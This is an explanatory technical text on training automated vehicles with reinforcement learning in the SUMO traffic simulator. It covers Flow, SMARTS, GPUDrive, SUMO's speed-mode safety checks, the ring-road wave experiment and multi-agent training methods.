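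At the end of an episode, the program has to return the cars to their starting positions. Restarting SUMO takes time, so Flow, the framework that Wu and colleagues built around SUMO, instead removes each vehicle and adds a new one with the same name at the original position (Kheterpal, Parvate and colleagues, 2018, *Flow: Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control in SUMO*). A vehicle added through TraCI does not appear on the road until the next step, and SUMO may fail to insert it if other traffic is in the way, so a program that reads the traffic straight after a reset may miss some cars. The moveTo command inserts a car at once, but without checking for collisions.

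Communication between SUMO and an external program can take longer than the simulation. In an undated test on a model of Bologna, with 9,000 vehicles and 5,000 steps, SUMO took 8 seconds on its own. When a Python program requested every vehicle's position separately at every step, the run took 90 seconds. Subscriptions, which make SUMO send chosen values automatically after each step, reduced this to 42 seconds. A C++ program took 80 seconds without subscriptions and 28 with them.

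The alternative is libsumo, a version of SUMO that runs inside the learning program's process and so needs no network connection. Its functions have the same names as TraCI's, and an existing Python script can often switch by changing one line. According to SUMO's *Libsumo*, only one program can control the simulation, the graphical display doesn't work on Windows, and parallel copies in Python need separate processes. Subscriptions, which can speed up TraCI, may slow libsumo down, so code that uses them may need changing.

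### Safety checks that override the policy

The learned car may not travel at the speed its policy commands. By default, SUMO lowers any commanded speed above the safe speed that the vehicle's car-following model calculates. It also limits acceleration and braking, and enforces speed limits, right of way and red lights. A number called the speed mode switches these checks on and off. It is the sum of the values chosen from this table.

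| Value | What it concerns | Effect of adding the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe speed | Check on |
| 2 | Maximum acceleration | Check on |
| 4 | Maximum deceleration | Check on |
| 8 | Right of way of vehicles approaching a junction | Check on |
| 16 | Braking hard for a red light | Check on |
| 32 | Right of way of vehicles already inside a junction | Check off |
| 64 | Speed limit | Check off |

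The default speed mode is 31, which leaves every check on. For compatibility with older versions, adding 32 or 64 turns a check off instead of on. A researcher who sets the mode to 0 to remove all checks therefore still has a car that obeys the speed limit and yields to vehicles inside a junction. Setting the mode to 96 turns every check off.

If the checks conflict, SUMO prioritizes the deceleration limit, then safe speed, then the acceleration limit, according to a 2018 reply on its mailing list. A car with all checks on can therefore still crash if another car cuts in too closely for it to stop in time, even with emergency braking.

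A designer who forgets that the checks are on can train a policy that never learns to brake. In the Krauss example from the previous section, the follower drives at 15 m/s, and SUMO's safe speed for the next one-second step is 13.3 m/s. A policy that accelerates at 1 m/s² commands 16 m/s, one that holds its speed commands 15 m/s, and one that brakes at 1 m/s² commands 14 m/s. SUMO moves the car at 13.3 m/s in all three cases, so if the reward depends only on how the cars actually move, it is also the same and training does not favour braking. The policy might accelerate towards every slower car without ever crashing in the simulator, but it would hit the first one in a vehicle without SUMO's check.

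A penalty for acceleration can make this worse. If the program calculates the penalty from the command, a command to brake at 1 m/s² reduces the reward and a command to hold the speed does not, although SUMO slows the car by 1.7 m/s either way.

When the checks are off, many early episodes end in a crash within seconds, so the learner gets little experience of ordinary driving. A designer who has forgotten that the checks are off may blame the reward or the learning algorithm for the crashes.

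In *SUMO speed mode safety check result at intersections*, a message to SUMO's mailing list, a user asked how a program can tell that a safety check has changed a command. The program can simply compare the commanded speed with the actual speed after each step. If they differ in, for example, a tenth of the steps, part of the measured performance comes from SUMO's checks.

The checks can also alter the simulated human drivers. Flow calculates their acceleration with its own Python version of the IDM and sends the resulting speed to SUMO. If the safe-speed check is on, SUMO limits that speed using the car-following model in the vehicle's definition, which is Krauss unless the user changes it. On the 260 m ring from the previous section, IDM drivers in steady flow travel at 4.82 m/s with gaps of 6.82 m. Subtracting SUMO's default standing gap of 2.5 m leaves 4.32 m, so with a reaction time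 of one second the Krauss rule allows only about 4.3 m/s. The check would slow the ring by about a tenth and might also weaken the waves under study.

Lane changes have their own setting, the lane-change mode. The default, 1621, allows SUMO's lane-changing model to make any change that doesn't conflict with a command. A learned car whose policy controls only its speed will therefore still overtake and move back to the right, and its reward will include the effects of lane changes the policy did not choose. Mode 512 stops these automatic changes but still requires safe gaps for changes the policy commands. Mode 256 prevents only immediate collisions.

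In mode 512, the learned car and the drivers around it adjust their speeds to make a commanded lane change possible. According to the 2018 reply, this coordination may fail if the program also sets the car's speed. Most learned cars receive a new speed at every step, so a car whose policy controls both speed and lane may have more trouble entering a gap than one whose policy controls only the lane.

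Kheterpal and colleagues also had to decide how to penalize crashes. A large penalty discourages crashes, but it makes the total reward vary so much between episodes that the policy has difficulty learning anything except how to avoid them. They ended the episode at the crash instead. If every step earns a reward of zero or more, the car then loses all the reward it could still have collected. But if rewards are often negative, a policy can score better by crashing early.

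They also used SUMO's checks, with speed mode 31 and lane-change mode 512, and added their own optional fail-safe. It limits the car's speed using an exact solution of the braking-distance rule that Krauß started from. The fail-safe is active in both training and testing, so the results are for the network and the fail-safe together, not for the network alone.

### Flow

Researchers who write the whole loop themselves make many small choices, and groups that choose differently can't easily compare results. Flow, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley first described in 2017, connects SUMO to existing reinforcement learning libraries and builds each experiment from seven modules. The table lists what Wu and colleagues used for each module in the ring experiment.

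| Module | What it fixes | Ring experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Roads, lanes, lengths and connections | One circular lane, 220 to 270 m long in training |
| Actors | The vehicles, or other things such as traffic lights, that receive commands | 22 cars, each 5 m long |
| Observer | The part of the traffic state that each controller receives | Own speed, gap and speed difference |
| Control laws | The rules or networks that turn observations into actions | The IDM for 21 cars, a neural network for one |
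| Dynamics | Routes, demand, randomness, traffic rules and physical or safety limits | Random noise in the IDM drivers' accelerations |
| Metrics | The measurements from which the designer builds the reward | Average speed of all cars, size of accelerations |
| Initialisation | Positions and speeds at the start of an episode | Cars evenly spaced and standing still |

The main benefit is that a researcher can change one module and keep the rest. For example, replacing the neural network with a hand-designed controller leaves the road, the other drivers and the measurements unchanged, so any difference in average speed comes from the controller. Wu and colleagues used this approach to compare their learned car with two controllers from Stern and colleagues' experiment.

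Because the observer is separate from the metrics, the reward can use information that the car does not have. The ring reward uses the speeds of all 22 cars, which SUMO supplies during training. On a real road, the policy needs only its three observations, which sensors on the car could measure.

The network module draws a new circle length from a set range for each training run of the simulation, so the policy has to work at many densities instead of learning the right speed for one.

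Flow's designers also wanted new driver models to be easy to write. Kheterpal and colleagues reported in 2018 that adding a model to SUMO required C++ code, that drivers with delayed reactions were difficult to implement, and that SUMO's own models could have problems with steps shorter than a second. In Flow, a driver model is a Python function that returns an acceleration. This makes simulations slower, because the program has to calculate and send a speed for each of these drivers at every step.

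### SMARTS

Flow's standard drivers follow formulas such as the IDM. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020) developed *SMARTS* (Scalable Multi-Agent RL Training School) because they wanted other road users to respond to a learned car in as many ways as people do. The team came from Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and University College London.

They argue that the automated cars of the time avoided interaction by slowing down and waiting whenever traffic became complicated. They report that other cars rear-ended the automated car in 57% of automated-car crashes in California in 2018 and sideswiped it in 29%, and they attribute these crashes to the automated cars' caution. The figures are weak evidence for this, because an inattentive driver can also run into a car that is driving normally.

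One of their main examples is the double merge, where two roads join and soon separate again. Cars from each side have to cross each other's paths to leave on the opposite side before the roads split. A car that waits for a perfect gap may get stuck at the split, while one that forces its way in relies on another driver to brake.

SMARTS divides the simulation among several programs, called providers, and advances them together. SUMO provides background traffic over the whole map. A vehicle provider built on the Bullet physics engine simulates car bodies, and a motion-plan provider handles specific manoeuvres such as U-turns and cutting in.

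The physics engine is necessary because SUMO treats a car as a rectangle with a position, a speed and a direction, but no turning wheels or steering. A driver model that outputs throttle, brake and steering therefore has nothing to control. SUMO's default lane change is also unrealistic, since a jump of about 3 m in one 0.1 s step implies a sideways speed of about 30 m/s. The physical model adds a body that turns when its wheels do, and researchers can replace the tyres or the vehicle to study a wet road or a flat tyre.

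#### The Social Agent Zoo

In SMARTS, the car under study is the ego vehicle and the cars around it are social vehicles. A social agent is a program that drives a social vehicle. It may be a few handwritten rules, a network trained on recorded driving or by reinforcement learning, or complete automated-driving software. The Social Agent Zoo is a shared library of these programs, and other researchers can add to it.

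Zhou, Luo and colleagues intended the Zoo to grow by adding drivers trained in one round to the traffic in the next, so each new learner would meet more varied and more competent drivers. Some agents must be based on real driving data or expert knowledge to keep the collection realistic. Learners that meet only one another can develop habits that no human driver shares, such as always leaving exactly enough room for another learned car.

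#### One car's trip through a bubble

Using these agents for every car in a city would take a lot of computing, and a car alone on a motorway doesn't need such an agent. SMARTS therefore uses them inside bubbles, regions that the researcher places around a junction or merge. A bubble can also depend on time or other conditions.

Suppose a bubble surrounds a double merge. A car starts as ordinary SUMO traffic, controlled by its car-following formula. When it reaches the bubble's outer boundary, SMARTS creates a physical vehicle and sensors for it, connects them to a social agent from the Zoo and starts the agent's program. The agent then takes over from SUMO, driving the car across the merge and competing with the learned car for gaps.

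SUMO still needs the car's position so that the drivers it controls can react to the car. TraCI's moveToXY command provides this by placing a vehicle at given coordinates after SUMO has made its own movements for the step. When the car leaves the bubble, SUMO resumes control and applies the car-following formula from the car's current position and speed.

If the agent has taken the wrong exit, SUMO may replace the car's route with the single street it is now on, depending on the options in the moveToXY command. The car then disappears at the end of that street unless the program sends it another command.

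Crossing a bubble's boundary can also change how a car drives. A car that drives impatiently under SUMO's control may become cautious when an agent takes over inside the bubble, then impatient again when it leaves. Researchers can limit training data collection to bubbles, which concentrates learning on difficult encounters. However, a learned car that forces its way through a merge then receives no penalty for a jam that forms behind it outside the bubble.

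#### Levels of multi-agent learning

Zhou, Luo and colleagues proposed six levels for how automated cars learn to deal with others:

- **M0:** the car follows fixed rules and does not learn.
- **M1:** it learns from its own experience, without coordinating with other learners.
- **M2:** it also learns to model other drivers, for example how likely one is to yield.
- **M3:** cars exchange information while they train but drive independently afterwards.
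- **M4:** a local group learns to reach an equilibrium, in which no car would gain by changing its behaviour alone.
- **M5:** cars take account of effects on traffic as a whole, such as a lane change that causes a jam five minutes later.

They placed most research on automated driving in 2020 at M0, with a few attempts at M1 and M2. The scale combines how a car learns with what it tries to achieve, so some experiments do not fit on it. The car in Wu and colleagues' ring-road experiment learns alone, as at M1, but its reward is the speed of all traffic, which is an M5 goal.

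### How fast the simulators run

SUMO's speed depends heavily on the work the learning program gives it. In the Bologna test, the Python program read about 25,000 vehicle positions a second for 90 seconds, which implies about 2.25 million vehicle updates. Without TraCI, SUMO made these updates in 8 seconds, or about 280,000 a second. More recently, *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), a study of traffic signals, measured SUMO on one core of a server processor. SUMO ran 1,800 steps a second on a grid of 16 junctions and 620 on a grid of 64.

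*LightSim* (2026), which presents a faster simulator for traffic signals, reports that TraCI adds 5 to 20 milliseconds to each step. Over a 3,000-step episode on the ring, that would add between 15 seconds and a minute. At the Bologna rate, moving the 22 cars for the whole episode would take about a quarter of a second.

Kheterpal and colleagues' measurements are in the same range. A batch of 144 ring episodes took 191 seconds on a machine with 16 processors, or about 21 seconds of processor time per episode, including the policy's calculations. Speeding up SUMO's traffic calculations would hardly shorten the run time. Sending fewer messages or switching to libsumo is more likely to help.

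Researchers can also run many copies of the simulator. SUMO's core simulation uses a single processor core, and its multithreading option does not yet speed it up meaningfully. Flow runs separate copies of SUMO with the same policy and combines their episodes into one update. Using eight 16-processor machines instead of one cut the time for a batch of 144 episodes from 191 seconds to 42. At the rental prices Kheterpal and colleagues paid, the cost of the batch rose from about 1.3 to 2.3 cents.

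*GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) runs hundreds of small traffic scenes at once on a graphics processor. It reached a peak of 2.3 million agent steps a second, where one agent step moves one road user once and calculates its observation. Nocturne, an earlier simulator that runs on an ordinary processor, managed 15,000. Training agents to reach their goals 95% of the time in ten scenes took less than three minutes in GPUDrive and about ten hours in Nocturne.

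The peak figure includes parked cars and others with nowhere to go. GPUDrive ran about 200,000 steps a second when counting only the agents that a policy needs to control. Kazemkhani and colleagues did not test SUMO, so any comparison is rough. SUMO's 280,000 updates a second on one core use simple formulas and produce no observations for a learner. When a Python program read a single value for each vehicle, SUMO's rate fell to between 25,000 and 50,000 updates a second. GPUDrive's advantage for training is therefore probably large, but much smaller than the gap between 2.3 million agent steps and 1,800 SUMO steps, because one SUMO step moves every car on the network.

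Training speed is uncertain even for GPUDrive. Kazemkhani and colleagues report 30 million steps an hour (about 8,300 a second) in one place and 200,000 to 500,000 steps a second in another.

GPUDrive gains this speed by simulating short recorded scenes from Waymo's driving data. Its road users repeat their recorded movements or follow policies trained in the simulator, and it has no IDM drivers. Its maps show road edges and lane lines but not how lanes connect, and road users disappear when they reach their goals. A stop-and-go wave takes about forty seconds to travel round the ring, so scenes that last only seconds are too short to study how a learned car affects it.

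Using trained networks as the other drivers can also be slow. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) used them in the TorchDriveSim simulator, where one simulated hour at a single junction took about ten hours to run. The driver model was designed for scenes of up to 20 seconds, so the researchers joined 360 ten-second segments to make the hour.

### Choosing a tool

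| Need | Suitable tool | The other drivers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on traffic as a whole | SUMO directly, or Flow | Formulas, over whole networks and long periods | Simple behaviour in close encounters |
| Close interaction at merges and junctions | SMARTS | Social agents inside bubbles, SUMO drivers elsewhere | More computing, and realism depends on the available agents |
| Very large amounts of training | GPUDrive | Recorded movements or trained policies | Short scenes, unsuitable for studying congestion |

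SUMO's rectangular vehicles are detailed enough for a project on traffic waves, which would gain little from simulated tyres. For a car that has to edge into a gap, the other drivers' responses matter more than the number of vehicles on the map. Researchers can also combine tools by training a policy quickly on short scenes in another simulator, then measuring its effect on congestion in SUMO. The policy would need the same observations and actions in both simulators, and it could perform worse in SUMO because the drivers there behave differently.

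Neither Flow nor SMARTS is an easy starting point for a new project. Flow's developers had largely stopped updating it by the early 2020s, while updates to SMARTS continued for a few years longer. Both were built for Gym, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated tasks, which OpenAI no longer maintains. GPUDrive uses Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Repeating an old Flow experiment will probably require installing old versions of SUMO and the learning libraries, or rewriting parts of the code.

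No single tool has replaced them. *VissimRL* (2026) describes SUMO-RL as a mature platform for learning with SUMO, but SUMO-RL controls traffic signals, not cars. RouteRL is for experiments on route choice. Eugene Vinitsky, one of Flow's developers, later worked on Nocturne and GPUDrive, which use recorded scenes instead of SUMO. To train cars in SUMO, a researcher can write the loop directly with TraCI or libsumo. Flow's seven modules are still a useful checklist of settings that a paper should report. A paper should also report the speed mode and lane-change mode.

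### Building scenarios with an AI agent

Language models can now help set up SUMO. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that learns by practising with the simulator. One part proposes a task that the agent has not yet mastered, a second writes and runs the scripts, and a third, the critic, checks the results. If the critic rejects them, the agent can try again, up to three attempts in all. It saves useful procedures as skills and records facts about SUMO in pages of notes, without retraining the language model.

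SimSkill started with 5 skills and 10 pages and accumulated 150 skills and 153 pages in about 80 hours on a laptop, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The skills and pages cover road networks, demand, signals, calibration and the analysis of results. Liu and colleagues then tested SimSkill with three language models on two sets of 40 new tasks. The saved skills and pages raised the success rate by up to 25 percentage points, but they did not help every model.

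The critic caught errors that a successful run would not have revealed. In one task, the agent concluded three times that SUMO lacked a function needed to simulate shared bicycles, and each time the critic showed that SUMO had it. In another, the agent tested a traffic-light controller with an arbitrary minimum green time of 8 seconds. The controller usually switched as soon as this limit allowed, so the result depended more on the limit than on the method.

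SimSkill also reports that restoring a saved SUMO simulation can insert some scheduled vehicles twice. A researcher who resets reinforcement learning episodes this way may train the policy in denser traffic than intended. With weaker language models, the agent sometimes stopped before the critic had run, so Liu and colleagues suggest using a separate program to check that every required step has run.

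The critic checks for failed runs, empty outputs, missing parts of the task and claims without evidence. A simulation in which 22 drivers on a ring never form a wave could pass all these checks, unless the task states that the traffic should jam.

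## Training one vehicle among simulated drivers: the ring road

The ring experiment that Wu and colleagues built in Flow is small enough to check by hand, so it makes a good worked example. Later studies have reused it with changes. In *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023), for example, the learned car on the same ring uses images of the road as its input.

### The task

Twenty-one cars driven by the IDM and one controlled by a neural network share a single lane for 300 seconds, simulated in steps of 0.1 s. The network takes control after the 75-second warm-up, and its only inputs are its car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two.

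The length of the track varies between episodes, from 220 to 270 m in training and from 210 to 290 m in testing. At these low speeds, an IDM driver in steady traffic keeps a gap of 2 m plus the distance covered in one second. With 22 cars, each 5 m long, on a track of length L, the speed that everyone could hold is therefore about

v = L/22 − 5 − 2

| Track length | Role | Cars per km | Steady speed |
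|---|---|---|---|
| 210 m | Shortest in testing | 105 | 2.5 m/s |
| 220 m | Shortest in training | 100 | 3.0 m/s |
| 260 m | Main comparison | 85 | 4.8 m/s |
| 270 m | Longest in training | 81 | 5.3 m/s |
| 290 m | Longest in testing | 76 | 6.2 m/s |

The learned car does not receive the length of the track. Flow's *Built-in Traffic Networks* points out that the car has to learn to tell the tracks apart and adjust its driving to each. A car that tried to hold 5.3 m/s on the 220 m track would keep catching up with the car ahead, and one that held 3 m/s on the 270 m track would delay all the others.

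The reward at each step has roughly this form, where a is the learned car's acceleration and c sets the weight of the penalty:

r = (average speed of all 22 cars) − c|a|

Cars cannot overtake on a single-lane loop, so over several laps they all have nearly the same average speed. Rewarding the learned car for the average speed of all 22 cars would therefore encourage much the same driving as rewarding it only for its own speed, even though its own speed makes up only 1/22 of that average.

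The two aims lead to different driving when the ring has a second lane. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares a "Global" and a "Greedy" policy on a two-lane ring with 44 cars. The greedy car may travel faster than the global one, apparently because it does more to smooth the waves in its own lane. It also flickers its turn signal frequently, which a car can't do in the single-lane task.

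### Training

Wu and colleagues trained the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities. The limit matters because one bad update can produce a car that blocks the road, and the next batch of experience would then come entirely from blocked traffic.

Both networks are tiny. One has two hidden layers of three units each and uses 28 adjustable numbers to turn the three observations into an average acceleration. The other is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network with memory, and has five hidden units.

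Training took six million samples and about six hours on three processors. At ten samples per simulated second, that is 167 hours of driving, or about a week. The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward forty seconds ahead keeps 67% of its weight, compared with less than 2% at a factor of 0.99. The higher factor therefore gives more weight to the later effects of a wave that the vehicle's own braking sends round the ring.

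Flow's *Tutorial 03* sets up a similar experiment but uses a different algorithm, PPO, and a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. It also limits the learned car's acceleration and braking to 1 m/s². At 4.8 m/s, such a car needs 11.6 m to stop. If its leader, 6.8 m ahead, braked to a halt at 3 m/s², the learned car would hit it even if both started braking at the same time. If a run with these limits has no crashes, the safety checks in Flow and SUMO may therefore be part of the reason.

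### How one car can stop a wave

The learned car leaves a gap, lets the gap absorb the leader's slowdown and passes on a smoother speed to the cars behind.

On the 260 m track, these IDM drivers most strongly amplify speed swings that repeat every 24 seconds. If the leader's speed swings this way by 1 m/s either side of its average while the learned car holds a constant speed, the gap between them grows and shrinks by 3.8 m either way. The steady gap is 6.8 m, so the learned car has room to hold its speed, and the driver behind it has no change in speed to react to.

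The learned car can make the wave fade without cancelling the swing completely. Twenty-one IDM drivers in a row, each adding about 3%, enlarge the swing by a factor of about 1.9. If the learned car passes on less than about 53% of each swing, the wave shrinks every time it goes around the ring.

A fully grown wave is harder to absorb. If the leader's speed swings by 3 m/s, a follower at constant speed needs more than 11 m of spare gap, and the steady gap is too small to provide it. The car has to drive slower than the traffic could for a while to widen the gap, then close it again as the wave dies out.

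How much road it can open follows from the length of the track. On the 260 m ring the cars leave 150 m free. If the other 21 drivers travel steadily at speed v and each keeps 2 + v metres, the learned car has

150 − 21(2 + v)

metres in front of it. At 4.82 m/s that is 6.8 m, at 4.5 m/s about 13.5 m and at 4.15 m/s about 21 m. Each extra metre in front of the learned car costs all the traffic about 0.05 m/s, so a good controller can't simply keep a large gap for ever.

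### Two reference speeds

Wu and colleagues judge a controller against two speeds, the average with all human drivers and a wave, and the steady speed without a wave. Neither is a strict limit. The steady speed applies only if the learned car keeps the same gap as everyone else. If it followed its leader at 2 m, the other 21 drivers would have more room and could travel at about 5.0 m/s. Wu and colleagues observed this effect when they put several learned cars in a row on a 230 m ring, where the steady speed is 3.45 m/s. The average speed settled at 3.70 m/s with three learned cars and 4.44 m/s with eleven, because the learned cars drove closer together than the IDM drivers did.

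The lower speed depends on the random noise in the drivers' accelerations and on how far the wave has developed when the measurement starts. A controller can also do worse than all-human traffic. For example, a car that drove steadily at 1 m/s would remove the wave but limit every car to that speed.

### The results

Both networks came close to the steady speed on every track length in the training range, and on lengths outside it. Wu and colleagues averaged ten runs for each length and counted only the last 100 seconds of each run, so the figures describe traffic after the controller has had two minutes to work and exclude the speed lost while clearing the wave. The network with memory reached the steady speed soonest. Networks trained among drivers without random noise also stabilised traffic with noise.

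The shortest test track is only 10 m shorter than any in training, and the longest is only 20 m longer. The steady speed never exceeds 6.2 m/s (22 km/h), so the ring experiments provide no evidence about waves at motorway speeds.

Percentages from this paper need care because its versions differ. The abstract of one version states an improvement of at least 40% over human driving, but that version's results table includes a gain of only 4%. The abstract of the 2017 version gives no percentage, and its text describes rings of 180 to 380 m. The paper also covers other road layouts, so gains are best quoted from the table entry for the relevant road.

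### The hand-designed controllers

Wu and colleagues compared the networks with two controllers that Stern and colleagues had designed for a real car. The simpler one, the FollowerStopper, keeps the car at a fixed target speed U and slows it only when the gap to the vehicle ahead becomes too short. The minimum gap depends on how fast the car is closing in.

| Commanded speed | Gap, not closing in | Gap, closing in at 3 m/s |
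|---|---|---|
| Zero | Up to 4.5 m | Up to 7.5 m |
| Between zero and the leader's speed | 4.5 to 5.25 m | 7.5 to 9.75 m |
| Between the leader's speed and U | 5.25 to 6 m | 9.75 to 15 m |
| U | Above 6 m | Above 15 m |

The controller treats any leader speed above U as U, so the car never exceeds U. The boundaries move outwards in proportion to the square of the closing speed.

The other controller, PI with Saturation, estimates a suitable speed from its recent average speed. It adds nothing to this average at gaps up to 7 m, 1 m/s at gaps of 30 m or more, and an amount that rises linearly in between. It then blends the result with the leader's speed and its previous command, so that it slows down when it gets too close.

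On the 260 m track, the FollowerStopper settled at 4.15 m/s, 14% below the steady speed. PI with Saturation performed best at 260 m, the length it was calibrated for, and worked adequately on less crowded tracks. On more crowded tracks, its performance fell quickly, until traffic moved almost as slowly as it did with only human drivers.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The comparison is fair in some ways. All the controllers used the same three measurements and ran in the same simulator among the same drivers. Wu and colleagues also tuned the FollowerStopper by choosing the highest fixed U at which it could stabilise the 260 m ring.

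However, the 4.15 m/s result is for a fixed target speed U, and a schedule of two or three targets might have closed much of the difference. They found that the FollowerStopper often failed if it started with a higher U, but could reach a higher speed if it was given a lower target first and then a higher one. The gap calculation may explain this. With U at 4.15 m/s, the car has about 21 m in front of it once traffic is steady, and it can hold its speed unless it closes in on the car ahead at nearly 4 m/s. With U at 4.82 m/s, it has only 6.8 m, and closing in at 0.9 m/s is enough to make it slow down and pass part of the wave on. The low target therefore clears the wave, and the higher one then recovers the speed.

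The networks had other advantages. They trained on many track lengths, while PI with Saturation kept its settings for a 260 m track throughout. They also trained for a week of simulated time among the same drivers used in the test, and their reward included average speed, which Wu and colleagues used to rank the controllers. The result shows that a learner can find a good controller without anyone retuning it for each density, but it is weaker evidence that no simple rule could match the networks.

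A simple rule can reproduce much of the behaviour. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* derives one from a policy trained on the single-lane ring. At its core, the rule accelerates the car at three quarters of a set rate when it is below a target speed and brakes at three quarters of a set rate when it is above it. The difficulty is choosing the target, but a designer who knows the track length and the IDM parameters can calculate it in one line.

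*The Lord of the Ring Road* (2022) makes a broader comparison, evaluating ten published controllers in more than 3,000 Flow simulations. The share of automated cars ranges from one car to all of them, and the measures include fuel economy, the largest gap and the time needed to stabilise traffic. The learned controller improved traffic most consistently across shares and arrangements. The controllers stayed the same throughout, so this comparison also favours a controller that needs no retuning.

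In *From sim-to-real*, Vinitsky (2022) later simulated a section of the I-210 motorway in Los Angeles and compared a learned controller with the FollowerStopper at target speeds from 1 to 8 m/s, and with a version he labelled "cheating". Testing a range of target speeds makes it much easier to see whether the learner beats the rule or only one choice of U. Vinitsky also judged the simulated waves very unrealistic, so the fairer baseline did not establish how the controllers would compare on the actual motorway.

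### What the result depends on

All 21 simulated drivers have the same parameters and differ only in their random noise, so the networks can learn a single relation between gap and speed that holds for every driver. If the drivers kept a time gap of 1.5 s instead of 1 s, the steady speed on the 260 m track would drop from 4.8 to about 3.2 m/s, and a policy that still aimed for 4.8 m/s would keep catching up with the vehicle ahead.

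With some driver models, there may be no wave to remove. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues tried other models on the ring and made one car brake hard for 1.5 seconds. Smoothly flowing traffic broke down into stop-and-go traffic when the cars followed the optimal velocity model, which sets a preferred speed for each gap. Cars following a bilateral model, which also takes account of the car behind, recovered by themselves.

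Wu and colleagues print two noise levels, 0.2 and 2, and the lower is probably correct. Flow's tutorial gives a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², and the documentation of Flow's controllers defines the noise setting as a standard deviation. With steps of 0.1 s, and ignoring the driver's own corrections, a setting of 0.2 makes a car's speed wander by about 0.06 m/s over a second, while a setting of 2 makes it wander by about 0.6 m/s, an eighth of the steady speed.

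*Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (2025) finds that random noise above a critical level produces stop-and-go waves even in a driver model that is stable against small disturbances. With strong noise, a controller has to keep handling new disturbances after it clears the first wave.

Wu and colleagues report that the networks left much larger openings in the traffic than the hand-designed controllers did, and that the network without memory left the largest. These openings probably appeared while the wave was dissolving, because a car travelling near the steady speed has only about 7 m in front of it. The ring has only one lane, but on a road with several, even temporary openings would attract drivers from the next lane. A car that cut in would use up the space meant to absorb the wave, and might force the learned car to brake. Wu and colleagues note that smaller openings would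 discourage such lane changes, and suggest accounting for this when designing rewards for more complicated roads.

On a ring, the learned car's followers are also the cars in front of it. If it slows down, it eventually slows its own leader, so it can set the speed of the whole ring. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) points out that on a straight road, a car that drives slower than its leader falls behind. The gap grows without limit, and the car no longer follows anyone. A policy for a straight road therefore needs to judge when to catch up, and the ring hardly tests this because the length of the track caps the gap.

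On the ring road, one car in 22 is learned (4.5%), and it meets the same wave again on every lap. With 99 human drivers for each learned car, the small swing in the earlier example would grow about twentyfold before reaching the next learned car. That car would then have to remove about 95% of the swing, instead of a little under half.

*Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (2021) identifies the closed loop and the absence of lane changes as the two features that limit what policies trained on a ring can do on motorways. On real roads a car affects only the traffic behind it, but on a small ring that effect soon travels round to the cars in front. The paper proposes training a policy first on a small ring with one learned car, then on longer rings with several, where the effect of its driving takes longer to return and it has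 to deal with other learned cars.

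## Training many vehicles: merges, junctions and route choice

On the ring road, one car learned while 21 drivers followed a fixed formula. With several learned cars, the designer also has to decide how many policies to train and whether to reward each car for its own progress or for everyone's.

### One controller, one shared policy or separate learners

A central controller is a single network that chooses all the learned cars' actions together from the whole traffic state. The number of possible combinations of actions grows quickly with the number of cars. If each car can accelerate, brake or hold its speed, 10 cars have 59,049 combinations and 30 have about 200 trillion. The network also usually has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, which suits a ring better than a merge, where cars come and go.

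Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, instead gave every car a copy of the same policy, with up to about 30 learned cars on the road at once. The probability of a combination of actions is then the product of the cars' separate probabilities:

π(a₁, …, aₙ | s) = π_θ(a₁ | o₁) × … × π_θ(aₙ | oₙ)

Here s is the traffic state, and oᵢ and aᵢ are car i's observation and action. All cars share the weights θ, so their combined experience trains one network. They can still behave differently because they observe different things.

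Separate learners each have their own network and treat the other cars as part of the environment. They can specialise, but each learns only from its own experience.

An individual reward, such as a car's own travel time, shows clearly how well that car did, but gives it little reason to stop at a junction so that a queue on the other road can clear. A common reward, such as the number of vehicles leaving the network, gives it that reason, but makes it hard to tell how much each car contributed. Yan and Wu used a common reward and expect that larger networks may need local rewards.

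### Why each learner faces a moving target

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with 22 drivers and two routes. Drivers on the shorter route must give way to those on the longer one. If everyone takes the shorter route, nobody has to give way and travel times are lowest. If everyone takes the longer route, a driver who switches must wait for the others to pass, so nobody gains by switching. Both patterns are stable, although the second is slower for everyone.

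When the researchers replaced one human driver with a learned car, every algorithm they tried soon found the best route, because the other 21 drivers did the same thing every day. They then let ten cars learn at once. If everyone starts on the shorter route, about five of the ten cars move to the longer one early in training, because they choose almost at random, and they delay the cars still on the shorter route. The shorter route now looks slow, although it would be best if the others returned to it. As the other learners change routes, a car's earlier travel times become a poor guide to either route.

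Only two of the seven algorithms learned the right route, although training lasted about 8,000 simulated days, or 22 years of daily commuting. Some failed even with only four learners. The two that succeeded, IPPO and MAPPO, are versions of PPO, which learns from recent experience and limits how much each update changes the policy. This limit probably helped, because it makes the other learners' behaviour change more slowly.

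### Centralised training with separate execution

Centralised training with separate execution uses the simulator's full information about the traffic to train the cars. Each car chooses its action from its own observation. A second network, the critic, receives information about all the learned cars and learns to predict the reward. Training uses these predictions to evaluate each action. After training, the cars drive without the critic.

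Suppose car A enters a junction and hits car B, which has pulled out at random while exploring. If A learns alone, it records only that entering the junction led to a crash. A critic that also receives B's action can link the crash to the combination of both cars' actions, so A is less likely to become too cautious. MADDPG, one of the algorithms in the SMARTS tests below, uses such a critic. MAPPO gives PPO a critic with information about the whole traffic state.

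Other methods divide an estimate of the group's reward among the cars. The simplest, VDN, adds up one value per car:

Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Qᵢ is the estimated value of car i's action. QMIX uses a network to combine these values into a total that never falls when one car's value rises. If each car chooses the action with its own highest value, the combination therefore has the highest estimated total.

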